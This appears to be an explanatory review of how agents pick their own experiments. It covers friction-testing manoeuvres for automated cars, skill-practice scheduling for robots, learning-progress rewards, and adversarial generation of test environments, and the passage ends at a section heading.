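A car brakes many times on an ordinary trip, so it might seem that it could work out the peak from those stops. The difficulty is that the curves for different roads can be almost identical at low force. The "brush model", a simpler equation than the Magic Formula, shows how close they are:

f = μ[ 1 − (1 − ks/3μ)³ ]

In this equation, k is the initial steepness of the curve. The table compares two roads whose curves have the same initial steepness (k = 30) but different peaks.

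| Braking force ÷ load | Slip if μ = 0.8 | Slip if μ = 0.5 | Difference in tread speed at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (gentle) | 0.35% | 0.36% | 1.4 mm/s |
| 0.2 | 0.73% | 0.78% | 7 mm/s |
| 0.4 (hard) | 1.65% | 2.08% | 59 mm/s |

For comparison, Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, simulated wheel sensors with a typical error equivalent to about 16 mm/s. A single reading could reveal the difference under hard braking, but not under gentle braking. Averaging many readings would reduce the random error but would not correct a wrong value for the tyre's radius. A 1% error in the radius shifts the measured slip by one percentage point.

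Real roads also differ in the initial steepness of the curve, and some researchers have tried to infer the peak from it. But Albinsson, Bruzelius and colleagues (2016) note in *Design of Tyre Force Excitation for Tyre-Road Friction Estimation* that nobody has found a straightforward relationship between the two. Tyre pressure and temperature also affect the steepness.

Sullivan and colleagues simulated a car that learned only from its driver's normal use of the pedals. It soon had a good estimate of the force its tyres were producing, but its estimate of the most force they could produce never settled. On the simulated dry road, the driver would have had to accelerate or brake at 10.8 m/s², more than the acceleration of a falling object, to reveal the full grip.

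Very slippery roads are the exception. If μ is 0.1, even gentle braking reaches the peak, so the car starts to slide before it can detect the ice. Production systems have worked in roughly this way, learning after a failure as PRODIGY did. *Measuring a reference friction potential by anti-lock braking tests* (Lajewski, Rauh and Müller, 2016) reports that driver-assistance and stability systems assumed either high or low friction and corrected the assumption when they reached the limit.

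### How hard does the test have to be?

Albinsson and colleagues studied how much of the available grip a car must use before it can estimate the maximum. They took measured curves for three tyres on wet asphalt and gravel, and fitted several tyre models to only the part of each curve up to a certain force. They then compared each model's predicted peak with the measured one.

With realistic sensor noise, the best model needed data up to about 60% of the peak to bring the average error in μ below 0.1. Without noise, the same model needed only 29%, so better sensors would allow gentler tests. The brush model needed at least 75% either way.

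An error of 0.1 in the estimated friction coefficient is tolerable on a road with good grip but serious on a slippery one. If a car estimates 0.9 and the true value is 0.8, it will need about 1.4 metres more than it expects to stop from 50 km/h. If it estimates 0.3 and the true value is 0.2, it will need an extra 16 metres. The study included no snow or ice, where accuracy matters most.

Aiming for 60% of the limit is also circular, because the car doesn't yet know the limit. Albinsson and colleagues therefore favour a steady ramp, in which the car gradually increases the force. The car can begin a ramp without knowing the limit, and it can stop at any point and still use the data it has collected.

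### Ways to load the tyres

A vehicle can test its brakes by braking one wheel to its limit for a short time. *Single Wheel Braking* (Lajewski, Rauh and Müller, 2020) describes this method, using special measuring wheels to record the forces. An emergency stop would also test the brakes, but other drivers do not expect one on an empty road. If the single braked wheel carries a quarter of the car's weight, the car slows only a quarter as hard as in a full stop. But braking on one side also turns the car. On a dry road, one wheel of a 1,600 kg car can brake with about 3,100 newtons, enough to pull the car noticeably to that side.

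Lajewski and colleagues used their method on public roads, checked it against full braking tests, and concluded that it did not endanger other traffic. However, Fichtinger, Edelmann and colleagues point out in *Slip slope change detection based on active drive force excitation* that keeping the car on course takes an expert driver. The method is better suited to surveying roads than to a taxi carrying passengers.

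Albinsson and colleagues avoid most of the disturbance by having the engine drive the front wheels harder while the brakes hold back the rear ones. The two extra forces cancel, so the car keeps its speed while all four tyres use more of their grip. In the 1,600 kg car, using 60% of the grip on a dry road takes about 3,800 newtons at each axle. The engine in their earlier test car could increase its force by 4,000 newtons per second, so reaching that level would take about a second.

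At 50 km/h, the rear brakes would then be turning about 52 kilowatts into heat. Holding that for one second uses about 0.015 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric car needs to drive 100 metres. A single test uses little energy, but continuous testing would drain the battery.

Stopping at 60% also leaves the tyres with plenty of grip for steering. A tyre has a roughly fixed amount of grip to share between braking and cornering, and the two combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. If braking takes 60%, 80% is still available for cornering (0.6² + 0.8² = 1). At 95%, only 31% is left, and at 100% there is none. But the car can only guess at these percentages. If μ turns out to be 0.2, the ramp will reach the limit of the rear tyres in 0.4 seconds, and the controller must detect the slip and release the brakes before the back of the car slides.

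This study's main results came from calculations on recorded tyre data, but the same researchers had already shown in a real car that opposed torques could work.

Fichtinger and colleagues use a much gentler version for an easier problem, detecting whether the surface has changed. Their electric car has a motor on each axle, and the controller slowly shifts drive force from one to the other and back. When both axles deliver the same force, their wheels slip by about the same amount, so comparing their speeds reveals nothing about the surface. Shifting the force makes the wheel speeds differ, and the difference is larger on snow because the tyres slip more for the same force.

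The researchers drove the car on a frozen lake with a thin layer of snow and on nearby dry asphalt, shifting about 500 newtons of force over an eight-second cycle. In the combined recordings, the estimator detected changes between the two surfaces only when the force was being shifted. The people in the car noticed no change in its behaviour, although they could hear the motors when the cycle was shorter than four seconds. The test does not measure peak friction, so a taxi could use it to detect a change in the road but not to predict its stopping distance.

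### A brake that explores during an emergency

A car that is already braking as hard as it can doesn't need a separate experiment to test the surface. *An Exploration-Exploitation Approach to Anti-lock Brake Systems* (Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents an anti-lock controller that uses dual control to learn the road's slip curve during the stop.

The controller keeps a large set of candidate slip curves. Each time it measures the speed of the car and its wheels, it gives more weight to the candidates that predicted the measurement well. For each of several possible changes in brake force, it then predicts the tyre's braking force and how the next measurement would change its estimate of the peak. It chooses the change it expects to bring the tyre closest to its maximum force. If the road changes from wet asphalt to snow halfway through the stop, the controller reconsiders discarded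 candidates, since one of them may now be right.

In simulations of snowy, wet and dry roads, this method reduced stopping time by up to 15% and stopping distance by up to 8.5% (about four metres on a 49-metre stop), compared with an established method that also searches for the peak. These are best cases, and the published tests did not use a real car. The controller also learns about the road too late to help with decisions made before an emergency, such as how fast to drive and how much space to leave.

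### When should the car run a test?

In their 2024 work, Sullivan and colleagues tried to obtain the same knowledge before an emergency. Their method, torque vectoring for active learning, pushes the rear tyres towards their estimated peak while the front wheels compensate, so that the car still accelerates or slows as the driver wants. It also decides when to do this, using three conditions:

1. The car expects the test to reduce its uncertainty about the maximum tyre force.
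2. Its predicted speed is low enough that a sideways disturbance during the test would not make the rear slide out.
3. The tyres have enough grip for both the test and the driver's request.

When all three conditions hold for long enough, the controller phases in the test over about a second, and later phases it out. Separate thresholds for starting and stopping keep the test from switching rapidly on and off. When the signal from the windscreen's rain sensor changes, the controller discards its estimates about the road and starts again from a wide range of possibilities.

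The team simulated a Jaguar XE for 400 seconds on a road that changed nine times between dry, wet and snowy surfaces. In one example, the controller identified the slip curve in half a second, and the whole test took about 2.5 seconds including the blending. On snow with a true friction coefficient of 0.3, it estimated 0.284.

The simulated car used an average of 10.4 kilowatts when testing its brakes, compared with 6.84 for normal driving. The tests used about 0.04 kilowatt-hours per change of surface, so a car would use much less on an ordinary road, where the surface changes less often. Continuous testing would take a theoretical 247 kilowatts. The car can also recover some of the energy through its motors when it brakes.

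In the simulation, the safety conditions also delayed testing. When the road changed from snow to wet asphalt at high speed, the car did not have enough spare grip for a full test. It had to wait up to 25 seconds, or around 800 metres at that speed, for the driver to demand less from the tyres. Wet asphalt has more grip than snow. If the road had become more slippery instead, the same delay could have been dangerous, and the conditions for a safe test would have been even harder to meet.

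The rain sensor is also an imperfect trigger. A bridge can freeze on a night without rain, and a controller that relies on the sensor may keep its confident estimate from the dry road before the bridge. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that temperature and humidity sensors could help. The first condition depends only on uncertainty, so the car may also run tests that could not change how it drives.

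*Invasive Active Dynamic Tests to Determine Surface Coefficient of Friction* (Heil, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a General Motors patent application, describes a car that takes more of the trip into account when scheduling a test. The car estimates the grip on the road ahead and its confidence in that estimate. Confidence is low if the car has driven a long way since its last test and there is some reason to expect a slippery surface. In that case, the car schedules a test for when the road is quiet, its speed is suitable and no sharp turns are coming up, preferably with no passengers on board. It can choose among several tests, such as braking a rear wheel or slowly increasing the drive force until a wheel slips.

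This design is a problem generator for brakes in almost every respect, but it tests them only where it has already flagged the surface as possibly slippery. The application gives no test results.

### Using the empty trips

Robotaxis often drive without passengers between fares, and *High-Slip-Ratio Control for Peak Tire–Road Friction Estimation Using Automated Vehicles* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using those trips for experiments. Normal driving mostly keeps tire slip below 5%, but an empty car can accelerate and brake hard enough to approach peak friction without making passengers uncomfortable.

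The controller uses a curve, measured in advance, that relates the strength of a manoeuvre to the expected error in the friction estimate. Stronger manoeuvres give smaller errors. The controller therefore searches for the sequence of accelerations with the smallest expected error that still avoids a collision in a bad case, where the car in front brakes as hard as it can and the car behind can brake only within a set limit. In simulation, the test car kept its distance from both.

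The team then drove a real automated vehicle on dry concrete behind an imaginary lead car. Repeated runs gave consistent estimates, and the car can reduce random error by combining them, halving it with four equally good runs. But consistent estimates can still share an error, and a dry road is the easiest place to try the method. A further problem on ice is that the collision check assumes the car will achieve its planned deceleration, which depends on the grip the test is meant to measure.

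| Experiment | Disturbance | Energy | Main risk | Where it has run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake one wheel to its limit | Slows the car and pulls it to one side | Some lost speed | Leaving the lane | Public roads |
| Oppose the axles, to about 60% of grip | Small, because the forces cancel | About 50 kW for a second on a dry road | Rear wheels slide if the road is worse than expected | Recorded tyre data, after an earlier trial in a car |
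| Shift drive force gently | Occupants felt none | Probably very little | Missing a change, or a false alarm | Frozen lake and dry asphalt |
| Explore during anti-lock braking | None beyond the emergency stop | None extra | Learning too late to slow down earlier | Simulation |
| Torque vectoring with a rule for when to test | Brief errors in acceleration | 10.4 kW on average, against 6.84 | Rear tyres have no grip left for cornering | Simulation |
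| Accelerate and brake hard on empty trips | Large, but with no passengers | Energy for repeated speeding up | Collision with a neighbouring car | Simulation and dry concrete |

The most informative of these experiments also leave the least spare grip. A taxi could run fewer of them by using the gentle shift all the time and a stronger test only when the surface appears to have changed. None of these studies tried that combination.

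### From one road to the next

A taxi can't test every stretch of road before driving on it, so it needs a way to apply what it has learned elsewhere. Ojala's method, FrictionMap, estimates the friction along a whole route after the drive. It first reconstructs the car's motion, using later readings to correct earlier ones. It then keeps only the moments when slip exceeded 15% and selects the five highest friction values from these in each 20-metre stretch. Finally, it fits a smooth curve through the selected points, with a margin of uncertainty.

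On a simulated route, the average error in μ was 0.050, compared with 0.103 for the best method that works during the drive. That method ignored readings when slip was too small to be informative. Without this filter, its error was 0.288, so using the data from gentle driving made the estimates much worse.

Ojala's simulated car accelerated, braked and steered sharply so that its tyres reached their limits. Ojala expects the map to be less accurate with ordinary driving, which rarely pushes tyres that far. A problem generator could use the margin of uncertainty to find the gaps in the map, and deliberate tests could fill them.

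Cars can also share their results. In the General Motors design, a car checks an online database for recent reports of slippery roads from the rest of its fleet. Sharing makes each test more valuable because many cars can use the result of a risk taken by one. But grip depends on the tyre as well as the road. Albinsson and colleagues note that different tyres can have different friction coefficients on the same surface, so a report from a car with winter tyres may overstate the grip available to one with summer tyres. Reports also go out of date as snow melts or water freezes.

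Weather data can help estimate grip on roads that no car has visited recently. The General Motors design includes a table that estimates friction from air temperature and rain, with moderate grip for a warm wet road and low grip for a cold wet one. But grip can vary widely in the same weather. Sullivan and colleagues cite friction coefficients of 0.3 to 0.9 for wet roads, which means stopping distances of 11 to 33 metres at 50 km/h. A camera that correctly identifies a wet road doesn't narrow that range. Weather data and cameras are therefore more useful for deciding where to test the brakes than for replacing the test.

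### Tests that people plan

People planned the largest set of brake tests described here. In *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests*, Müller and Müller report 2,080 measurements that their team at the Technical University of Berlin took in and around the city, with funding from a car-industry research association. The team chose 32 braking points on city streets, country roads and motorways, all within ten kilometres of a weather station. On each run, the driver braked once at every point, hard enough to activate the anti-lock system. The researchers averaged the deceleration over half a second and divided it by g to get the friction coefficient.

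On dry roads, the values ranged from 0.66 to 1.05 for asphalt, 0.67 to 0.99 for concrete and 0.53 to 0.85 for cobblestones. These ranges overlap so much that the type of surface is a poor guide to grip. Standard road surveys aren't a reliable guide either. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute uses a truck that drags an angled wheel over wetted road, and its readings had a correlation of 0.61 with brake tests made at the same time (1 would be perfect). For a common pendulum device, the correlation was 0.07 on dry roads and 0.34 on wet ones.

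A fixed plan has an advantage over letting an agent choose, because it includes roads the agent might wrongly think it understands. But a fixed plan doesn't change in response to the results. Most of the Berlin braking points were on asphalt, so the drivers kept measuring the surface they had the most data on. An agent could have moved on to cobblestones or slush once the results on dry asphalt mostly matched its predictions.

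Robotaxi companies also test their cars in difficult conditions that people choose. Waymo (2017) said it had been testing in cold weather since 2012 and would spend that winter in Michigan. When it announced a service in Detroit, Waymo (2025) said it had regularly tested in the city in winter, and in heavier snow in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. In its Minneapolis announcement, Waymo (2025) added California's Sierra Nevada and Upstate New York to the list. MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis* (2025) reported that the cars there still had a driver behind the wheel.

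The tests still matter as services move north. Hughes (2026), in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?*, reported that experts thought Waymo would need more training data and time to handle snow. In November, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) reported that Tesla and Waymo were bringing robotaxis to the Detroit area. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo adds radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These sensors can help a car recognise snow, but they don't measure how well its tyres grip.

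Waymo's *Creating an all weather driver* (2025) gives the company's fullest description of how its cars handle slippery roads. The system distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road, and reduces speed, acceleration and braking when it detects low traction. Each car also gathers data like a "mobile weather station". The cars do all of this in response to conditions they meet on the way, and Waymo does not describe them braking to find out how much grip they have.

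No public documentation describes a deployed vehicle choosing its own brake experiments. The prototypes can carry out such tests, but in the trials on real roads, researchers decided where the car would go and which tests it would run.

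## Should an agent practise what it does worst?

A household robot may have twenty or more skills, such as picking up a toy, closing a drawer and sweeping a table, but only a few spare hours to practise them. The obvious way to choose is to practise whichever skill fails most often.

Kumar, Silver and colleagues (2024), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, call this rule "Fail Focus" and show its flaw with a robot that must leave a ball on a table. The table slants, so the ball rolls off wherever the robot puts it. Placing the ball is therefore the robot's weakest skill, and under Fail Focus the robot keeps practising it without improving. One side of the table is rough enough to hold a ring, and the ball will stay put inside the ring. The robot could learn to place the ring there if it stopped practising with the ball.

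The rule's other fault is that a weak skill may not matter. If nobody asks the robot to open the bottom drawer, getting better at it doesn't improve the robot's work. In the worst case, the robot spends all its free time practising a skill that it can't improve and doesn't need.

### Estimate, extrapolate, situate

Kumar and colleagues propose a different rule, called Estimate, Extrapolate and Situate (EES). Each skill is a short program with numbers that the robot can adjust, such as the coordinates on the table where it releases the ring. Practice improves the robot's choice of those numbers. A skill's competence is the probability that it achieves its intended effect.

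The robot first estimates each skill's competence, usually from a handful of trials. It starts with an optimistic belief, a Beta(10, 1) distribution, which is roughly equivalent to having seen ten successes and one failure. If the skill then succeeds twice and fails six times, the robot estimates its competence at 12/19, or 63%, although the raw success rate is 25%. This optimism keeps the robot from giving up on a skill after a bad start.

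Next, the robot predicts how much another round of practice would help by assuming that its best recent improvement will happen again. If its success rate at placing the ring has risen from 40% to 60%, it predicts 80%. If its success rate at placing the ball has stayed at zero, it predicts zero. Kumar and colleagues also tried a more elaborate statistical model, but in early tests it did no better and its behaviour was harder to interpret.

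Finally, the robot situates the skill in its tasks. A plan works first time only if every skill in it works, so its chance of success is the product of their competences:

P = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

This assumes that each skill's chance of success doesn't depend on how the earlier ones went, but an awkward grasp can spoil the placing that follows. The robot recalculates P with one skill's competence raised to its predicted value, and averages the result over the tasks people have recently set. It repeats this for every skill and practises the one that gives the highest average.

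Suppose the best plan for the slanted table has three uncertain steps. The robot has to pick up the ring (90% chance of success), place it on the rough side (60%) and drop the ball into it (50%), so the plan works 27% of the time. The table of skills also lists two that the plan doesn't use.

| Skill to practise | Competence now | Predicted competence | Predicted chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
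| Pick up the ring | 90% | 92% | 27.6% |
| Place the ring | 60% | 80% | 36.0% |
| Drop the ball into the ring | 50% | 60% | 32.4% |
| Place the ball straight on the table | 1% | 1% | 27.0% |
| Open the bottom drawer | 20% | 60% | 27.0% |

EES chooses the ring, whereas Fail Focus would choose the hopeless placement and a rule that maximised only the gain in competence would choose the drawer.

An agent should practise its weakest skill if practice would improve every skill in its plan by the same amount. Raising a competence c by Δ multiplies the plan's chance of success by 1 + Δ/c, so the same gain helps more when c is lower. If all three skills in the robot's plan would improve by ten points, it should practise dropping the ball, its weakest skill.

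Practice also takes preparation. Before the robot can practise sweeping two toys into a bin, it may have to use up to 19 other skills to get the toys, brush and bin into position.

### From simulation to a Spot robot

The team compared EES with seven other methods in three simulated environments, running each method ten times. EES consistently needed the least practice to reach a high success rate. In one environment, the robot had to cross 25 rooms to turn on a light, and one of its skills, a jump to the last room, never worked. Fail Focus wasted practice on the jump, as it did on the slanted table. The third environment, a playroom with toys to tidy up, had no impossible skills, but EES still did better. Its advantage therefore came partly from choosing skills that the tasks needed.

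Changing the task in the simulated playroom showed this directly. When the goal was to put two toys in the bin, the robot practised sweeping an average of 110 times per run and never practised dropping a toy in by hand. When the goal was to put in only one, it practised dropping 306 times and never practised sweeping. Sweeping is harder, but it can clear both toys at once.

Kumar and colleagues then ran EES on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics with an arm on its back. They did five runs of one to three hours in each of two environments. In each run, the robot attempted three test tasks after every stage of practice.

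| Skills executed so far | Ball on the slanted table | Tidying the playroom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 15 tasks | 8 of 15 tasks |
| 120 | 3 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| 240 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

The robot clearly improved without anyone resetting the scene between attempts. But the team had time to test only EES on the real robot, so the evidence that EES beats other rules comes from simulation.

### When looking one step ahead fails

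EES considers one more round of practice on one skill at a time. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that this may be too short-sighted, and *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problems this can cause.

In one example, a robot can earn a reward of 1 by using a single skill, or a reward of 4 by using two other skills in sequence. Each skill initially succeeds 10% of the time. The robot has 20 practice trials, and each one raises the practised skill's success rate by ten percentage points.

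The single skill currently has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and one trial would raise that to 0.2. One trial on either of the other skills would give the two-skill route an expected reward of only 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.08. A robot that looks one step ahead therefore practises the single skill until it has mastered it, which takes nine trials and earns a reward of 1. It assigns no value to the remaining eleven trials, because no single trial on another skill would improve on that reward.

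A robot that plans all 20 trials together can spend nine on each of the other two skills, master both, and earn 4.

The right choice depends on how many trials the agent has. The table extends the example to other numbers of trials, with those for the two-skill route split as evenly as possible between its two skills.

| Trials available | Expected reward from the one-skill route | Expected reward from the two-skill route |
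|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The robot should practise the easy route if it has fewer than seven trials and the hard one from the start if it has more, although the first few trials on the hard route will appear to achieve nothing. It has to know in advance how many trials it will get. Vats and colleagues argue that robots often do know this, because their owners know when the robots will be idle.

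### How Deliberate Practice spends a budget

Their method, Deliberate Practice, first predicts a learning curve for each skill. The version they mostly use is a straight line that stops at 100%:

competence after b trials = min(1, p + Δb)

Here p is the current competence and Δ is the gain per trial. The robot starts with a supplied guess for Δ and updates it with a running average of the gains it observes. The method can also use a curve that flattens as the skill improves.

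The robot then has to divide a budget of B trials among its skills to maximise expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards use the best plan available. This is a nested optimisation problem, because the robot has to find the best plan for each division before it can score it. There are 231 ways to divide 20 trials among three skills, but about 10¹⁶ ways to divide 250 trials among ten.

Vats and colleagues showed how to solve both problems at once. They represent a plan by a set of numbers μ(s,a), each of which is how often the robot expects to be in situation s and use skill a there. The combined problem is to choose the practice trials b and the plan μ together:

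maximise Σ r(s,a) μ(s,a)

subject to Σₐ μ(s,a) = e(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a, b) μ(s′,a) for every situation s, and Σ bᵤ ≤ B

The first line is the expected reward, where r(s,a) is the reward for using skill a in situation s. The first constraint keeps the plan consistent by letting the robot act in a situation only as often as it gets there. It may start there, with probability e(s), or arrive from another situation s′. P is the predicted probability of that move after b trials of practice, and γ is a discount that gives later rewards slightly less weight. The second constraint keeps the total number of trials within the budget.

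The two problems can be merged because they have the same objective. For any fixed division of trials, the best μ gives exactly the reward of the best plan, by a standard result in linear programming (strong duality). The solver can therefore search over b and μ together without losing accuracy.

The remaining difficulty is that P and μ are both unknown and the constraint multiplies them. In the two-route example, if the robot uses x trials on the first skill of the pair and y on the second, its expected reward is 4(0.1 + 0.1x)(0.1 + 0.1y). Such products can give a problem several peaks. Mastering the single skill is a minor peak, because moving one or two trials elsewhere lowers the expected reward.

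To find the solution with the highest reward, the solver calculates an upper limit on the reward that any solution in a group could earn. If that limit is below the best reward found so far, it discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group and repeats the calculation on each part. When no groups remain, the best solution found is provably optimal. If the solver stops early, it can still report how far its answer could be from the optimum.

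The robot then practises the chosen skills in the order the plan uses them, because it needs the early ones to reach the situations where it can practise the later ones.

### Drawers and breakfast

Vats and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object into one of three drawers. The reward was 1 for the top drawer, 2 for the middle one and 4 for the bottom one. Open upper drawers blocked the lower ones, so the robot had to learn to close them to earn the higher rewards.

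Deliberate Practice prepared for the top drawer with a budget of 100 trials, the middle drawer with 150, and the bottom drawer with 250. The other methods tested were EES, random practice, practising the weakest skill, and practising the skill with the largest predicted gain. They all practised for the easiest drawer whatever the budget. Deliberate Practice performed about as well as EES at 100 trials. At 150 and 250, it did significantly better than all the other methods, averaged over five runs.

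In a larger version with four objects and 22 skills, where the most rewarding plan needed ten skills in a row, random practice outperformed EES. With such long plans, EES often predicted that one more trial of any skill would make no difference, and it had no rule for choosing a skill in that case. Random practice improved some skills that turned out to be useful. The same can happen in the two-route example. If the robot split its eleven spare trials at random between the other two skills, six on one and five on the other, its expected reward would rise from 1 to 0.7 × 0.6 × 4 = 1.68. Deliberate Practice avoids this problem because it calculates how to divide the whole budget, which took at most six minutes.

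The team also had a real two-armed robot make breakfast. It could already pick up food and put it down. Making toast earned a reward of 1 and required learning to press the toaster's lever. Making hot oatmeal earned a reward of 2 and required learning both to open a microwave and to close it. With a budget of 30 practice trials, the robot worked on the skill it needed for toast. With 60, it worked on those it needed for oatmeal and earned the higher reward. The test was small, with only two budgets and two breakfasts, but it involved forceful contact with real appliances, which is hard to simulate accurately.

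### What "optimal" depends on

Vats and colleagues proved that Deliberate Practice finds the best division of the budget, given the predicted learning curves. If those predictions are wrong, the division may work poorly.

Suppose the last skill in the two-route example actually improves by one percentage point per trial instead of ten. The robot masters the first skill of the pair in nine trials and spends the other eleven on the second, which reaches only 21%. Its expected reward is 0.84, less than the 1 that the short-sighted robot earns. If the robot notices the slow progress within two trials of practising the second skill, it still has nine left, just enough to master the single skill instead.

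Vats and colleagues recognise that overly optimistic guesses can lead the robot to pursue plans it has no time to learn. They suggest using cautious guesses or including the uncertainty in the calculation. The current calculation treats the predicted curves as certain, so the robot never uses a trial just to find out how quickly a skill improves, even where that information would be worth more than the trial.

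Progress is also hard to measure. If a skill's true success rate stays at 50%, the rate measured over ten trials will typically be off by about 16 points, and two batches of ten will typically differ by about 22 points through luck alone. EES is especially vulnerable to this noise because it bases its prediction on the best recent improvement. A running average reduces the noise but responds more slowly to real changes.

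Both methods depend on people to list the skills and describe when each can start and what it should achieve. Deliberate Practice finds the best plan the robot can build from that list. If the list did not include closing a drawer, the robot could not discover that closing the top drawer would let it reach the others.

### Rewarding progress when there is no task

EES and Deliberate Practice also require information about which tasks the robot will face. An older line of research covers what an agent should practise when nobody has given it any tasks.

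One answer is to reward the agent for surprise. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes a 1990 design in which the agent learned to predict what it would observe and earned a reward in proportion to its prediction errors. This sends the agent to places it can't yet predict, including some that no agent could learn to predict.

Schmidhuber illustrates the difference with coloured boxes. Every red box contains a new pattern that the agent can easily learn, and every blue box contains random noise. Suppose the agent's prediction error on one red pattern falls with study from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, while its error on the noise stays at 0.5. An agent that seeks large errors will leave the pattern once its error there drops below 0.5, and will then watch the noise indefinitely. This is called the "noisy TV problem", after an agent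 that cannot stop watching a screen of static.

In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward to the expected improvement in prediction. The agent now gets 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1 for the pattern, and nothing for the noise. Once it has learned one pattern, its best choice is to open another red box. Rewarding accurate predictions would not work either, because the agent could get the reward by always staying in the dark. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) points out that such a life would be perfectly predictable and uninteresting.

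Prediction error mixes epistemic uncertainty with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data the agent collects. Expected information gain separates the two in principle, because the agent learns nothing about how the world works from noise, but it takes a lot of computation when the agent learns from images.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed the idea of learning progress for robots. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007), a robot divides the situations it meets into regions and tracks its progress in each. *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines* explains that robots of this kind learn easy skills before harder ones, although nobody sets the order. They avoid both what they have mastered and what they can't learn, because they aren't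 improving at either.

Progress can mean better predictions or better skills. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes Oudeyer and Kaplan's distinction between knowledge-based and competence-based rewards. Knowledge-based rewards suit an agent meant to learn how the world works, while competence-based rewards suit one meant to practise skills.

### Does rewarding progress work?

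Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested a modern version of the knowledge-based reward. One neural network in their agent predicts the next observation, and a second predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is this predicted old error minus the first network's actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale.

In one test, the agent drove a simulated car in a valley, and the researchers measured how many combinations of position and speed it visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that replaced its true readings with random numbers.

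| What earns the reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error, limited to what the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The method based on prediction error explored well when no noise was available, but very little when it was. Noise reduced exploration least for the learning progress method, but without noise that method explored less than the other two. Its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because its results varied widely across the five runs.

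*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) tested the competence-based reward on an agent with many impossible goals, a larger version of the slanted-table problem. The agent was a small language model in a text-based world with 25,000 goals. Of these, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene with no water, and only 0.1% were achievable goals of growing a carnivore. An agent that chose goals uniformly at random for 500,000 attempts would spend about 400,000 on impossible goals and 500 on achievable carnivore goals.

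MAGELLAN estimates the agent's current and slightly earlier chances of success at each goal, and mostly chooses goals in proportion to the difference. It counts declines as well as gains, so the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. Because it learns which goals are similar, an attempt at one goal also updates its estimates for related ones. Among the methods without expert help, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in every category. A method that used expert-defined groups of goals learned faster, since it could rule out the impossible goals as a group. Even late in training, MAGELLAN chose one goal in five at random, which gave the agent a chance to start improving at goals where it had made no progress.

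Progress alone is a weaker guide, however, when an agent knows its tasks. In the simulations by Kumar and colleagues, practising the skill with the largest expected gain did about as well as Fail Focus and worse than EES, because many of the gains were in skills the tasks didn't need.

In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a robot added to its list of skills before it was given any tasks. Language models propose something to try, write the code to control the robot, check the result and save any code that works as a new skill. The system favours combinations of objects and skills that it has rarely tried, and tasks whose skills succeed about half the time.

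After 50 rounds of this practice in simulation, a standard robot agent that used the new skills completed 32.3% of its test attempts. It completed 23.2% without practice and 24.7% after 50 rounds of randomly chosen tasks. The success rate rose by 24 and 16 percentage points on the two sets of tests that varied the objects, but by six points or less on the other four, and random practice did better on two of those four. On a real robot, the skills learned in simulation raised the number of successes from 24 to 31 out of 80. The robot still had to build every new skill from basic commands that the researchers supplied, which limited how delicately it could handle objects.

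## How are tests built that are hard enough to expose a weakness but not impossible?

The robots in the previous section chose what to practise, but their surroundings mostly stayed the same. A generator that works in a simulator can change the surroundings too. It can move walls, send a car across the agent's path or steer two aircraft towards each other without hurting anyone. This gives it far more experiments to choose from, but most are useless because the agent either passes easily or has no chance of passing.

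Some researchers build these situations, which they call environments or levels, for agents to practise in. Others use them to look for rare failures in systems that people want to deploy, such as automated cars.

### Why an adversary builds impossible levels

A designer who wants hard levels might train a second program, an adversary, to build them, and reward it whenever the agent does badly. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), the agent has to reach a goal by going around obstacles, and an adversary trained this way walls off the goal. No agent can score anything there, so the adversary already gets the highest possible reward, and no other level would increase it. The agent learns nothing because every route it tries fails.

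Placing obstacles at random avoids this, but random blocks rarely form corridors and rooms. An agent trained only on scattered blocks has never had to find its way through a maze.

Limiting an adversary's strength keeps a test from becoming impossible only while the limit stays low. Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot against an adversary that could twist its joints. They first limited the adversary to a tenth of the robot's own strength and raised the limit to full strength over 300 rounds of training. The adversary could then make hopping impossible, and the robot's score fell to zero and stayed there.

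Testers of automated cars have met a similar problem. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) trained a program to make a simulated car fail. It learned to fill the road with dense fog, which disabled the car's perception and stopped it mid-drive. That failure is useful to find once, but a program that can earn its reward with fog every time has no incentive to test other situations, such as left turns.

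### Rewarding the gap between two agents

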